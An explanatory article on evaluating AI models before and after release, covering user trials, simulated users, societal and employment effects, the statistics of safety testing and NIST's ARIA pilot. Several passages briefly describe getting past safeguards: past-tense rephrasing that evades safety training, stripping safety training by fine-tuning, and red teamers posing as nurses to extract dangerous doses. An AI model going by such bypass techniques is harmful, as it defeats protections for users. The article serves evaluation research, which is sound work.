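Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 "real interactions". That study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, assessed over 307,000 calls to an AI agent that educates patients, follows up after treatment and handles administrative tasks. Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, describes these as "test calls" by 6,234 clinicians it had hired, and counts its 1.85 million calls with patients separately. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when patients call.

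The expert test gave encouraging results. The agent gave correct advice in about 80% of calls to the first version and 99.38% of calls to the fourth. The rate of advice that could cause severe harm went from 0.06% to 0.10% and then to 0.00%. A rate that rounds to 0.00% can be as high as 0.005%. *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) reports that the company has had more than 115 million live interactions with patients, so a rate of 0.005% would mean about 5,750 cases. Clinicians also know what information a nurse would need, while many participants in the Oxford trial did not.

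### Gaps that close as models improve

Some gaps between test scores and useful work have narrowed quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Reviewers judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

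This score is a better surrogate than an exam result because reviewers grade finished work, which is what the client wants, although a real client might change the instructions halfway through or disagree with the reviewers. The score cannot show what will happen to freelancers' jobs, which is a question about society. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% suggests that models often failed at real projects in 2025 because they lacked the ability, and that better models have partly overcome this. The models in the Oxford trial, however, could already identify the conditions, so more medical knowledge would have helped their users very little.

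Better models can also take over part of the user's job. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO asks questions and orders tests, so it does not rely on the patient knowing what to mention. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 doctors solved 19.9%, but they were not allowed to use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues.

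Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a later study, published in *Science*, that made a fairer comparison by giving the doctors reference materials. On very hard simulated cases from the same medical journal, the AI made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, and general doctors with those materials did so 36% of the time. On more typical simulated emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the general doctors 47%.

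A correct diagnosis is a surrogate for better health, because it improves health only if a treatment exists and somebody acts on the diagnosis in time. A simulated case also provides accurate findings on request, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or skip a test. Finally, the study compared AI with doctors, but in many clinics a doctor would use the AI. Doctors may ignore its good advice or accept its bad advice.

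Tests on difficult published cases also provide little information about false alarms. Suppose a system flags a rare disease in 95% of people who have it and 5% of people who don't. If 10 patients out of 10,000 have the disease, the system will correctly flag nine or ten and wrongly flag about 500, so only about 2% of the people it flags will have the disease. The system would score 95% on a test made up entirely of people with the disease, but that score would not reflect the 500 unnecessary investigations. The emergency cases in the *Science* study are closer to ordinary practice, but only a trial with patients can show whether their health improves.

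### User studies before release

A study with real users is most practical before release if the task is short and the outcome is common. The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

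Researchers need about 370 people in each group to distinguish 35% from 45%. A company that trains foundation models can afford an online study of that size. Researchers need about 9,000 people in each group to distinguish 35% from 37%, the improvement that perfect medical knowledge might have brought in the Oxford trial. They need about 235,000 in each group to detect that a new model has doubled the rate of a harm from one user in 10,000 to two. No developer can realistically run a study that large before release, so evidence about rare harms to users has to come from other sources.

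Long tasks cost much more. Hong and colleagues' participants spent about 22,600 paid hours in the laboratory, based on the average attendance reported. The trial took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after it ended. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial. A company that waited for such a trial before every release would often have a newer model ready by the time the trial ended.

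Trials with patients also need a working product and clinics willing to use it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (health workers who treat patients but are not doctors) to work with or without an AI assistant. The trial randomised clinicians instead of patients because clinicians may apply what they learn from the assistant to later patients. The main analysis covered 9,347 visits over about twelve weeks. The model cost an average of $0.04 per patient, or less than $200 for the whole AI group, so computing was a trivial part of the effort.

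Written cases are much easier to repeat than trials with patients, because researchers can give the same cases to every new model. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases, with doctors grading the answers without knowing who had written them. Such cases are useful for deciding which models to test in a trial with patients, but they cannot replace the trial.

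Ethics limits what researchers can test, regardless of funding. The Oxford participants worked on invented cases, so a wrong answer could not hurt them. Researchers can't ask a suicidal person to rely on a chatbot of unknown safety, or withhold ordinary care to create a control group. They also can't let novices try to make a dangerous virus, so Hong and colleagues had novices make a harmless one, with an ethics board supervising and biosecurity experts advising. This was safer but added another surrogate, because success with a harmless virus may not predict success with a dangerous one.

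Control groups should be easier to recruit before a model is released, because nobody depends on it yet. METR struggled to find programmers who would work without AI once they had grown used to it. Before release, the control group can use the models already on the market, which is also the more useful comparison for a developer deciding whether to release another. Emotional dependence and loss of skill are harder to study before release because they may take months to develop. To study them, a developer could first offer the model to a limited group and follow those users for longer.

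### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to have another model play the user. According to Harvard Medical School, CRAFT-MD, a test published in January 2025, put four models through conversations resembling a doctor's visit. All four did well on exam-style questions but worse in conversation. The framework can run 10,000 conversations in two to three days, faster than a study with people could. Simulated users also let developers test models in dangerous situations without hurting anyone, as OpenAI does with its conversations about self-harm.

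In the Oxford trial, however, simulated conversations failed to predict the problems that real participants had, according to Nature Asia. This is likely because simulated patients tend to be too cooperative and to mention the important symptoms too early. In the formula above, a simulated user who describes the case perfectly and accepts every correct answer has a and c equal to 1, so the result is the model's own score of 95%.

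Researchers can instruct a simulated user to be vague, forgetful or distrustful, but they need data from real people to know how strong and how common these traits should be. One way to get this data is to run the same scenarios on several models, with both real people and simulated users. If the models rank in the same order with both, and the success rates are similar, simulated users could replace people in tests of the next model. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison when models or users change substantially, and run separate comparisons for groups such as teenagers or people who are ill.

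Even without such a check, a failure with a realistic simulated user is a good reason to investigate, because a real person could write the same messages. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, since real people may behave in ways the simulation leaves out. Some outcomes also can't be measured by having a model play the user, such as whether a novice can grow cells or whether a lonely teenager becomes more or less lonely after six months of conversation.

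## From effects on users to effects on society

A model's effect on society depends not only on how it affects each user, but also on how many people use it, who they are, what they would have done without it, and how their use affects everyone else. The same model can therefore benefit society in one product and harm it in another.

### A sum over people

For any one outcome, such as hours of work saved or money lost to fraud, an evaluator can write a model's societal impact as a sum:

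impact = n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + n₃d₃ + … + s

Each n is the number of people the model reaches in one group, such as lawyers or teenagers. Each d is the average change per person in that group, compared with what would have happened without the model. The term s is the effects people have on one another, including on people who never use the model. If a student wins a scholarship with an application that a model improved, the student's gain counts toward d, and the loss to the student who would otherwise have won counts toward s.

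Suppose a model answers 98% of legal questions correctly. In one case, 2 million lawyers subscribe to it. In the other, a phone maker builds it into the search box of 200 million phones, so people use it by default. The numbers below are invented, and a "mistake" means somebody acts on a wrong answer.

| Per year | 2 million lawyers | 200 million phone users |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 500 | 10 |
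| Questions in total | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Wrong answers (2%) | 20 million | 40 million |
| Share of wrong answers that people act on | 5% | 80% |
| Mistakes with the model | 1 million | 32 million |
| Mistakes without the model | 2 million | 20 million |
| Change in mistakes | −1 million | +12 million |

On average, each lawyer makes 0.5 fewer mistakes per year, and each phone user makes 0.06 more. The change per phone user is much smaller, but there are a hundred times as many phone users as lawyers. The result also depends heavily on what people would have done without the model. If the phone users would have made 40 million mistakes a year without it, perhaps because few of them can afford a lawyer, the model prevents 8 million mistakes a year.

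Before release, a developer can measure the 2% error rate with a model-level test. It can use trials with individual users to estimate how often people act on wrong answers and how they do without the model. It can only forecast how many people the model will reach. A company that plans to put a model on 200 million phones knows a good deal about its reach, but a company that publishes its model's weights knows much less, because anyone can build a product with them.

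The effect on society is the hardest part to estimate in advance. If people use a model on their phones to send millions of extra legal complaints, courts may become slower for everyone. A trial with 1,000 people would not reveal this, because 1,000 people are too few to slow down a court.

### Adoption and institutions

Adoption varies widely even when the same models are on sale everywhere. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

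Adoption also differs among businesses. Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *Entreprises françaises*, compared firms in twelve euro-area countries and found that French firms report much lower adoption than the others. Firm size and industry do not explain the gap. French firms more often name data, privacy and ethics as obstacles.

Adoption doesn't guarantee a large effect, either. According to Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (2026), more than two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026. They used it mostly for support work such as sales and administration, and the economic effects were limited.

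A public institution may be unable to use a model that works. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, to find pupils who may need a health check. The team collected its first data and built an early model within two months, but extending data collection to other schools took more than six further months because each site required approval and coordination. The school calendar also limited when the team could collect data. The second tool looks for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. Before a wider rollout, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, safeguards against stigma, and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff.

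Legara and colleagues propose checking five things before an institution adopts a particular system:

- whether its approvals, training and daily work fit the system
- whether it can collect and share suitable data
- whether it has qualified people to review the results and act on them
- whether it can pay for maintenance after the pilot
- whether the law permits the planned use

The answers might justify a limited pilot but not a full rollout. The framework comes from only two projects, and nobody has yet shown that it predicts which rollouts succeed. Still, even an accurate screening tool cannot help a child if the school has nobody to refer the child to.

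### Competition, shared models and slow changes

Competition can reverse the direction of an effect. Chopard, Cotet and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, describe two opposing channels: AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive and so stimulate activity. Suppose AI multiplies output per worker by A, and firms pass the whole saving on to customers through lower prices. If sales rise by about e percent for each 1% fall in price, then:

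new employment / old employment = A^(e − 1)

With a 25% rise in productivity (A = 1.25), employment falls by about 11% if e is 0.5 and rises by 25% if e is 2. A productivity trial can estimate A, but e depends on how customers respond to lower prices. The calculation also assumes that firms lower their prices. Genre and Parpais, who analysed the Banque de France's survey of about 7,000 firms, report that firms expect no significant fall in their selling prices over the next three years, and a moderately negative effect on employment.

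When many products depend on one model, they can also fail together. Suppose 100 banks use 100 different models to detect fraud, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault on any given day. On average, one bank has a fault each day. If all the banks use the same model, the average is still one bank a day, but all 100 have a fault at once on three or four days a year. Testing a single model would give the same 1% fault rate in both cases. In a speech for the Banque de France, Beau (2026) reported that nearly all French banks and insurers now use AI and that this already affects the central bank's work on financial stability.

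Skills and trust change more slowly, and a short trial would miss the changes. A junior accountant who lets a model check the books may lose little skill this year, but in ten years may be unable to spot the model's mistakes. People who have fallen for several fabricated photographs may begin to doubt real ones, which harms photographers who have never used AI.

### Predicting effects on jobs

Employment is the best-studied example of inferring effects on society from test results. Researchers began with exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published an influential set in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), for which people and GPT-4 rated the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US government database. A task was directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time needed to do it without lowering the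 quality. It was indirectly exposed if this would require extra software built around the model. All other tasks were unexposed.

Their middle score, called β, counts a directly exposed task as 1 and an indirectly exposed task as 0.5. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three are directly exposed and four indirectly, then:

β = (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5

The score covers only possible time savings, so it does not mean that half the jobs will disappear. It leaves out whether employers will buy the software, whether they will use the saved time to produce more or to employ fewer people, and how customers will respond. Researchers also disagree about what counts as exposed. DG Trésor, the French treasury, cites estimates from 5% to 60% of all jobs.

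### What employment records show

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, combined β scores with records from the US payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Employers had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

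The 19% is a difference between two groups of occupations, and the total effect on jobs could be much smaller. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. A gap can also appear without any loss of jobs. Suppose 100 young people would have entered exposed occupations and 100 would have entered others, but ten of the first group choose other occupations instead. Everyone still has a job, but the numbers become 90 and 110, an 18% gap.

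Exposed occupations also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. Many are office jobs that require a degree, and people can often do them from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted for these differences when they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table gives the results for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms with records going back to 2018.

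| Adjusted for | Difference in employment change (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, is an obvious alternative explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the study and consider the AI explanation flawed. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, but the adjustment relies on data from before 2020 and may not reflect how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

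Adjusting for education has a larger effect, halving the gap. After all three adjustments, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. But adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. If AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, it would hurt graduates' jobs, and the adjustment would count that loss as an effect of education.

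The pandemic explains part of the history. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have lost about 17 more points since, for a total loss of about 30. The end of the pandemic boom cannot easily explain the later 17-point loss.

The size of the national gap is uncertain because ADP's customers are not typical employers. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in a large government survey, with a range from −5.5 to +1.1. In a summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the changes.

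*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found a similar change in France. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations, but fewer contracts have ended and the total number of employees has not discernibly fallen. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported the headline figure of 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for young people. This figure measures hiring rather than jobs lost to AI, and employers have fewer vacancies to fill when fewer people leave. Remote work also complicates the French results, because jobs that people can do from home are easier to automate, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026).

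Statistics Canada was more sceptical. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that the agency found young people may have more trouble getting a job, but that AI is not necessarily the reason. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026), youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests a common cause, such as a weak economy. AI could also have reduced hiring in exposed jobs, but that would appear as a larger fall there.

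*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), an earlier Statistics Canada study, lists several other possible causes of recent trends, including the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. The Bank of Canada also sees no broad change in the labour market, but it found signs that jobs in the most exposed occupations may be harder to get than in 2019.

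The American and French results make it fairly likely that something has reduced the hiring of young people in exposed occupations, and AI is a plausible cause. But all these studies concern AI in general, so a developer cannot learn from them how much its own model contributed or what would happen if it released the next one.

### Monitoring after release

Developers and researchers have three main ways to measure effects once people are using a model, and the law requires some monitoring.

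Developers can analyse how people use a model without staff reading the conversations. For the Anthropic Economic Index, Claude sorts conversations by work task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model. Anthropic publishes the shares and leaves out tasks with too few conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used three releases of the index, the latest from April 2026, to compare occupations. Where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had grown about 8 percentage points less. Collaborative use showed no clear relationship with employment in this age group. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved in the slower growth, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce such a pattern. However, the index covers one company's users, relies on Claude's own classification,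 and cannot show what people did with the answers.

Incident databases collect reports of harm. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies largely on the press. Such records can establish that a harm occurs, but not how common it is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images was well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity was limited. The number of reports depends on three things:

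reports = uses × rate of harm × share of harms reported

If reports of harm double, the model may have become twice as harmful, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may be covering it twice as much. The developer knows how much people use its model, so it could publish that figure alongside the reports to let readers check the second explanation.

Researchers can also compare early and late adopters by subtracting the change among late adopters from the change among early ones, which removes any trend that affects both equally. Bergeaud and colleagues found that total employment at French firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a growing firm may adopt it sooner, which could hide job losses. Competition could also hide job losses. If AI lets adopters cut prices and staff, their rivals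 may lose customers and cut staff too. The comparison would then show no difference even though total employment had fallen.

A developer could reduce the first problem by releasing a product in randomly chosen towns first. If researchers compared whole towns, they would measure some of the effects that users have on their neighbours and competitors. They would still miss effects that cross town borders, such as a change in national news coverage.

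### Whether institutions can keep up

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI transformative. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They think researchers should then ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient, instead of treating today's trials as fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

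The evidence from French firms and schools fits this view. Most larger French firms adopted generative AI within a few years, but few had changed enough to gain much from it, and the school tools still lacked approvals long after they worked. If organisations generally change this slowly, governments have time to observe many effects and respond to them.

The opposing view is that capabilities can improve faster than institutions adapt, so waiting for observed harm means acting too late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

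Employment research shows how long evidence of societal effects can take to emerge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out, and economists still disagree about its cause. By contrast, the best score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. Studies of older models may therefore provide little evidence about which jobs current models can do.

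Adoption can also be much faster when a new model is added to an existing product. A company needs years to bring a chatbot to 200 million people, but it can then give all of them a more capable model in a day. Organisations would still need time to change how they work, but individual users could start relying on the new model immediately.

The argument about slow organisations is strongest for effects that require many people to change their habits, such as higher productivity or fewer junior jobs. It is weaker for harms that a few people can cause, which have a small n and a very large s in the sum. One person who uses a model to make a biological weapon does not need a new workflow or a manager's approval, and the victims need not be users.

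Kapoor and colleagues want to detect early signs that AI is automating AI research, because that could speed up progress in capabilities. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. They also consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. For example, a hospital that can keep working during a cyberattack is better protected whether the attacker used a new model, an old one or no model at all.

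## What a well-run evaluation can establish before release

Before a model's release, evaluators can answer some narrow questions with confidence, but they can't foresee all of its effects. In general, the more a claim depends on conditions outside the test, the weaker the evidence for it. Evaluators can often calculate in advance whether a test is large enough to support the claim they want to make.

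### Claims that tests can support, from strongest to weakest

A well-run evaluation can most strongly establish that a model has a capability. If a model has written a working cyberattack and a second team has reproduced the result, the model can do it, whatever happens after release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures evidence by how much more likely a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a testing procedure reports a false success one time in 100, a reproduced success favours the claim by about 100 to 1. Finding nothing is very weak evidence that the capability is absent, because a model that rarely shows it would usually produce the same result.

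A claim that a model is better or worse than its predecessor on a defined task is almost as strong, because many faults in a test affect both models alike and partly cancel out. The two models need the same prompts, tools, grader and number of attempts, and the comparison can still mislead if only one of them has seen the questions in training. The comparison also doesn't show that either model is good enough, so, as Palia and colleagues point out, it can justify choosing one version over another without justifying the release of either.

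A failure rate is harder to establish because the test prompts have to be a random sample of a specified kind of use, such as health questions from British adults. The sample must also be large, since a clean test of n prompts rules out only failure rates above about 3/n. Kaur asks how well a clean test can distinguish a failure rate p from a rate half as high, the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The clean result is more likely under the lower rate by a factor of:

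[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. A clean result on it gives a factor of about 14 if p is 1%, which is strong evidence, but only 1.3 if p is 0.1%. Evaluators need roughly 4.6/p prompts to reach a factor of ten, which is about 460 if p is 1% and 460,000 if p is one in 100,000.

A single failure can be evidence for a higher or a lower failure rate, depending on which rates are compared. One failure in 520 prompts supports a rate of 0.1% over 0.05%, but it also supports 0.5% over 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would typically have failed about five times.

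Evaluators can also measure how well a safeguard withstands a stated amount of effort. They might report, for example, that ten experienced people each spent 40 hours trying to get past a filter and failed. The result depends on the attackers' skill, knowledge and time, so it describes only the attacks they tried. Its value also depends on how much more often those attacks break weak safeguards than strong ones. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones, so it is nine times as likely to fail against a strong safeguard as against a weak one. If the attack instead breaks 85% of strong safeguards, it is only 1.5 times as likely to fail against a strong one. Evaluators could find out which case applies by first trying the attack on safeguards of known strength.

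The claim about how much a model helps a defined group of people is the weakest on this list. Only a user trial can measure this directly, and even the eight-week biology trial's results were consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

### Claims that tests cannot support

No test before release can show that a model has no unknown failures. Engineers of conventional systems try to list every hazard before operation, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) considers this infeasible for AI, because some capabilities and risks appear only in conditions that resemble real use. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers got around models' safety training by phrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Testers can now check for this trick, but they cannot check for tricks that are still undiscovered.

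A test cannot show that a model will stay safe after someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, but the developer can try specific modifications and report the results. It might report, for instance, that its engineers removed the safety training with 200 examples and an hour of computing. That result applies only to the effort reported, and a more determined person might do more damage.

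The total effect on society is also out of reach, since a developer can only forecast it before release.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

Some researchers doubt that testing a model can answer questions about safety at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about misuse have no answer until somebody specifies the setting in which the model is used. A phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link, may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails.

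Narayanan and Kapoor make similar arguments about biology and disinformation. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that never helped bioterrorists would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A model that wrote only true statements could still help mislead people. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did.

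They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included intimate images made without consent, then withdrew that exception because a model cannot determine whether the person consented. A developer may still choose to block all nude images, since this would harm legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would.

They would put most defences outside the model, such as email scanners and account monitoring. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, also starts from the problem that the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it. The paper proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users, so a verified virologist could get an answer that an unverified user would not.

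Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule. Some safety measures work best in the model, others in the system or the setting, and developers have to decide case by case.

The best reason to test models is to find dangerous capabilities. A model that cannot help design a nerve agent cannot do so in any product, unless someone adds that ability through tools or training. Evaluators can therefore judge the capability without knowing who will use the model, although they would need to know that to judge the likelihood of misuse. Testing for capabilities matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because people who download them can leave out every filter and monitor, and the developer has controlled only the model itself.

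The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss misuse, and they want red teamers to give early warning of what attackers can do with the best models. They would also judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. Evaluators can report that a model has a capability, or how often it refuses certain requests. To call the model safe, they also need to say for whom, in which product and compared with what.

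### The steps of a good evaluation

Suppose a company offers a general assistant in English and Swahili and wants to replace it with a new version. Its staff worry about unsafe medical advice. All the figures in this example are invented.

The company begins by naming the decision and the claim it requires. "The assistant is safe for health questions" is too vague to test. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, calls for a stated claim, test method, acceptance criterion, population, workload, version and treatment of uncertainty. The company decides that it will test whether, when adults ask about their health, fewer than 0.5% of the new version's first answers are unsafe in each language. An answer is unsafe if two doctors who speak the language agree that following it could cause serious harm or delay urgent treatment.

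The company also fixes the pass criterion before it sees any results, so that it can't choose a standard that the new version happens to meet. The whole 95% interval for the failure rate must lie below 0.5% in each language, because a combined rate could be low even if the model did well in English and badly in Swahili. A named manager has to decide that this risk is acceptable and defend the decision, because the 0.5% threshold can't be calculated.

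The testers use the exact version the company plans to release, including its instructions, its search tool and its filter that blocks dangerous doses. They draw 4,000 health questions in each language at random from messages that users of the old version agreed to share. They don't translate the English questions into Swahili, although that would be cheaper, because Swahili speakers may ask about different illnesses and medicines, and many mix English words into their questions.

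The testers ask the old version the same questions as a baseline. The doctors grade all 16,000 answers without knowing which version produced them. With two doctors per answer and two minutes per reading, grading takes about 1,070 hours of doctors' time.

Random questions are a poor way to find the worst the assistant can do, so skilled testers need to look for it separately. They spend 100 hours in each language trying to get a dangerous dose past the filter, using follow-up questions, false claims to be a nurse and anything else they can think of. Their successes do not count towards the failure rate, because ordinary users do not behave this way.

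The company keeps the questions away from the staff who train the model, because if they leaked, the test would soon measure what the model had memorized. It gives them to a university hospital under a confidentiality agreement so that outsiders can still repeat the test. The hospital reruns the test and tries to reproduce the most serious failures. Outsiders are also more likely to search hard for serious problems. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a developer that builds a powerful attack on its own model may discover a danger it cannot fix and would then have to admit.

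The new version gives 8 unsafe answers in English, or 0.20% (95% interval 0.09% to 0.39%), and 22 in Swahili, or 0.55% (95% interval 0.34% to 0.83%). Only the English result meets the criterion. Because the Swahili interval includes 0.5%, Palia and colleagues would call the evidence indeterminate, and they warn against basing a positive claim about safety on such a result.

Keeping the old version might not protect anyone, because it gave 30 unsafe answers in Swahili. The company could release the new version in English, send Swahili health questions to a more cautious system, and test that system on fresh questions.

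Finally, the company states how long the result remains valid. It will repeat the test after six months, because users' questions change, or sooner if it changes the model, instructions or filter or opens the assistant to children. It also decides before release which records to keep. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information on failures and on how much people used a system may be impossible to recover later. If the company counts health conversations in each language from the first day, it can later calculate the rate of reported harm.

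The company also runs a trial in which 800 English-speaking adults read descriptions of invented symptoms and choose where to seek care, half using the assistant and half using a search engine. The table shows what all this evidence supports.

| Claim about the new version | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| It can recommend a dangerous dose in Swahili | One such answer, which the hospital reproduced | Does not show how often this happens |
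| It gives fewer unsafe answers than the old version in English | 8 against 20 on the same questions, a fall of 0.3 points (margin of error 0.2) | The fall in Swahili, from 30 to 22, could be chance |
| Fewer than 0.5% of its English answers are unsafe | 8 in 4,000; interval 0.09% to 0.39% | Covers first answers only, and users who agreed to share messages |
| Fewer than 0.5% of its Swahili answers are unsafe | 22 in 4,000; interval 0.34% to 0.83% | Indeterminate, so it does not pass |
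| Its filter withstands 100 hours of skilled attack | 2 dangerous doses in English, 11 in Swahili | The filter failed in both languages, and better attackers may do more |
| It helps English speakers choose the right care | 44% correct, against 41% with a search engine (margin of error 7 points) | No clear benefit, and no evidence about Swahili speakers or real patients |

### The ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA programme attempts to combine several kinds of evidence about the same application. Each scenario in its pilot stood in for a more serious risk. A TV guide that had to avoid spoilers represented systems that hold private or dangerous information. A meal planner that had to respect dietary needs represented harms from personalisation, such as bias, and a travel planner represented confident false statements.

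Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) report scores for three of the seven applications in *Branching Out*. They used expert annotations of 196 sessions and questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable. They then combined the answers step by step, so a reader can trace the overall score back to individual questions.

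| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The worst conditions differed across the three kinds of test. The meal planner did badly in model testing but fairly well with people. Its model testing used only eight prompts, including one asking for burgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better" (NIST, 2025). Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, that the model may handle single automated prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. The pilot's results can't show which explanation is right.

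The overall score is the highest of the three, so those eight prompts determined the meal planner's 6.30. An average would have been about 4.2. Taking the highest score is cautious because a good result in one kind of test cannot offset a bad one in another, but it also means that a small, noisy test can determine the overall score.

In field tests of the TV guide, the typical tester reported no spoilers but found the application only moderately helpful and complete, a shortcoming that a search for spoilers could have missed. Annotators still recorded rule violations in these tests, perhaps because NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a violation.

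Across the whole pilot, seven annotators labelled 508 conversations. Their calibrated judgments were that 49 cases contained a violation and 218 did not. The violation rate in those 267 cases was 18%, which is weak evidence about ordinary use because many of the testers were trying to cause violations.

Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the applications, since each did a different task and the scores had no margins of error. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not designed for oversight or certification. The pilot showed that the three kinds of test can give different results for the same product, which is a good reason to run more than one. It did not show that the combined score predicts what happens after release.

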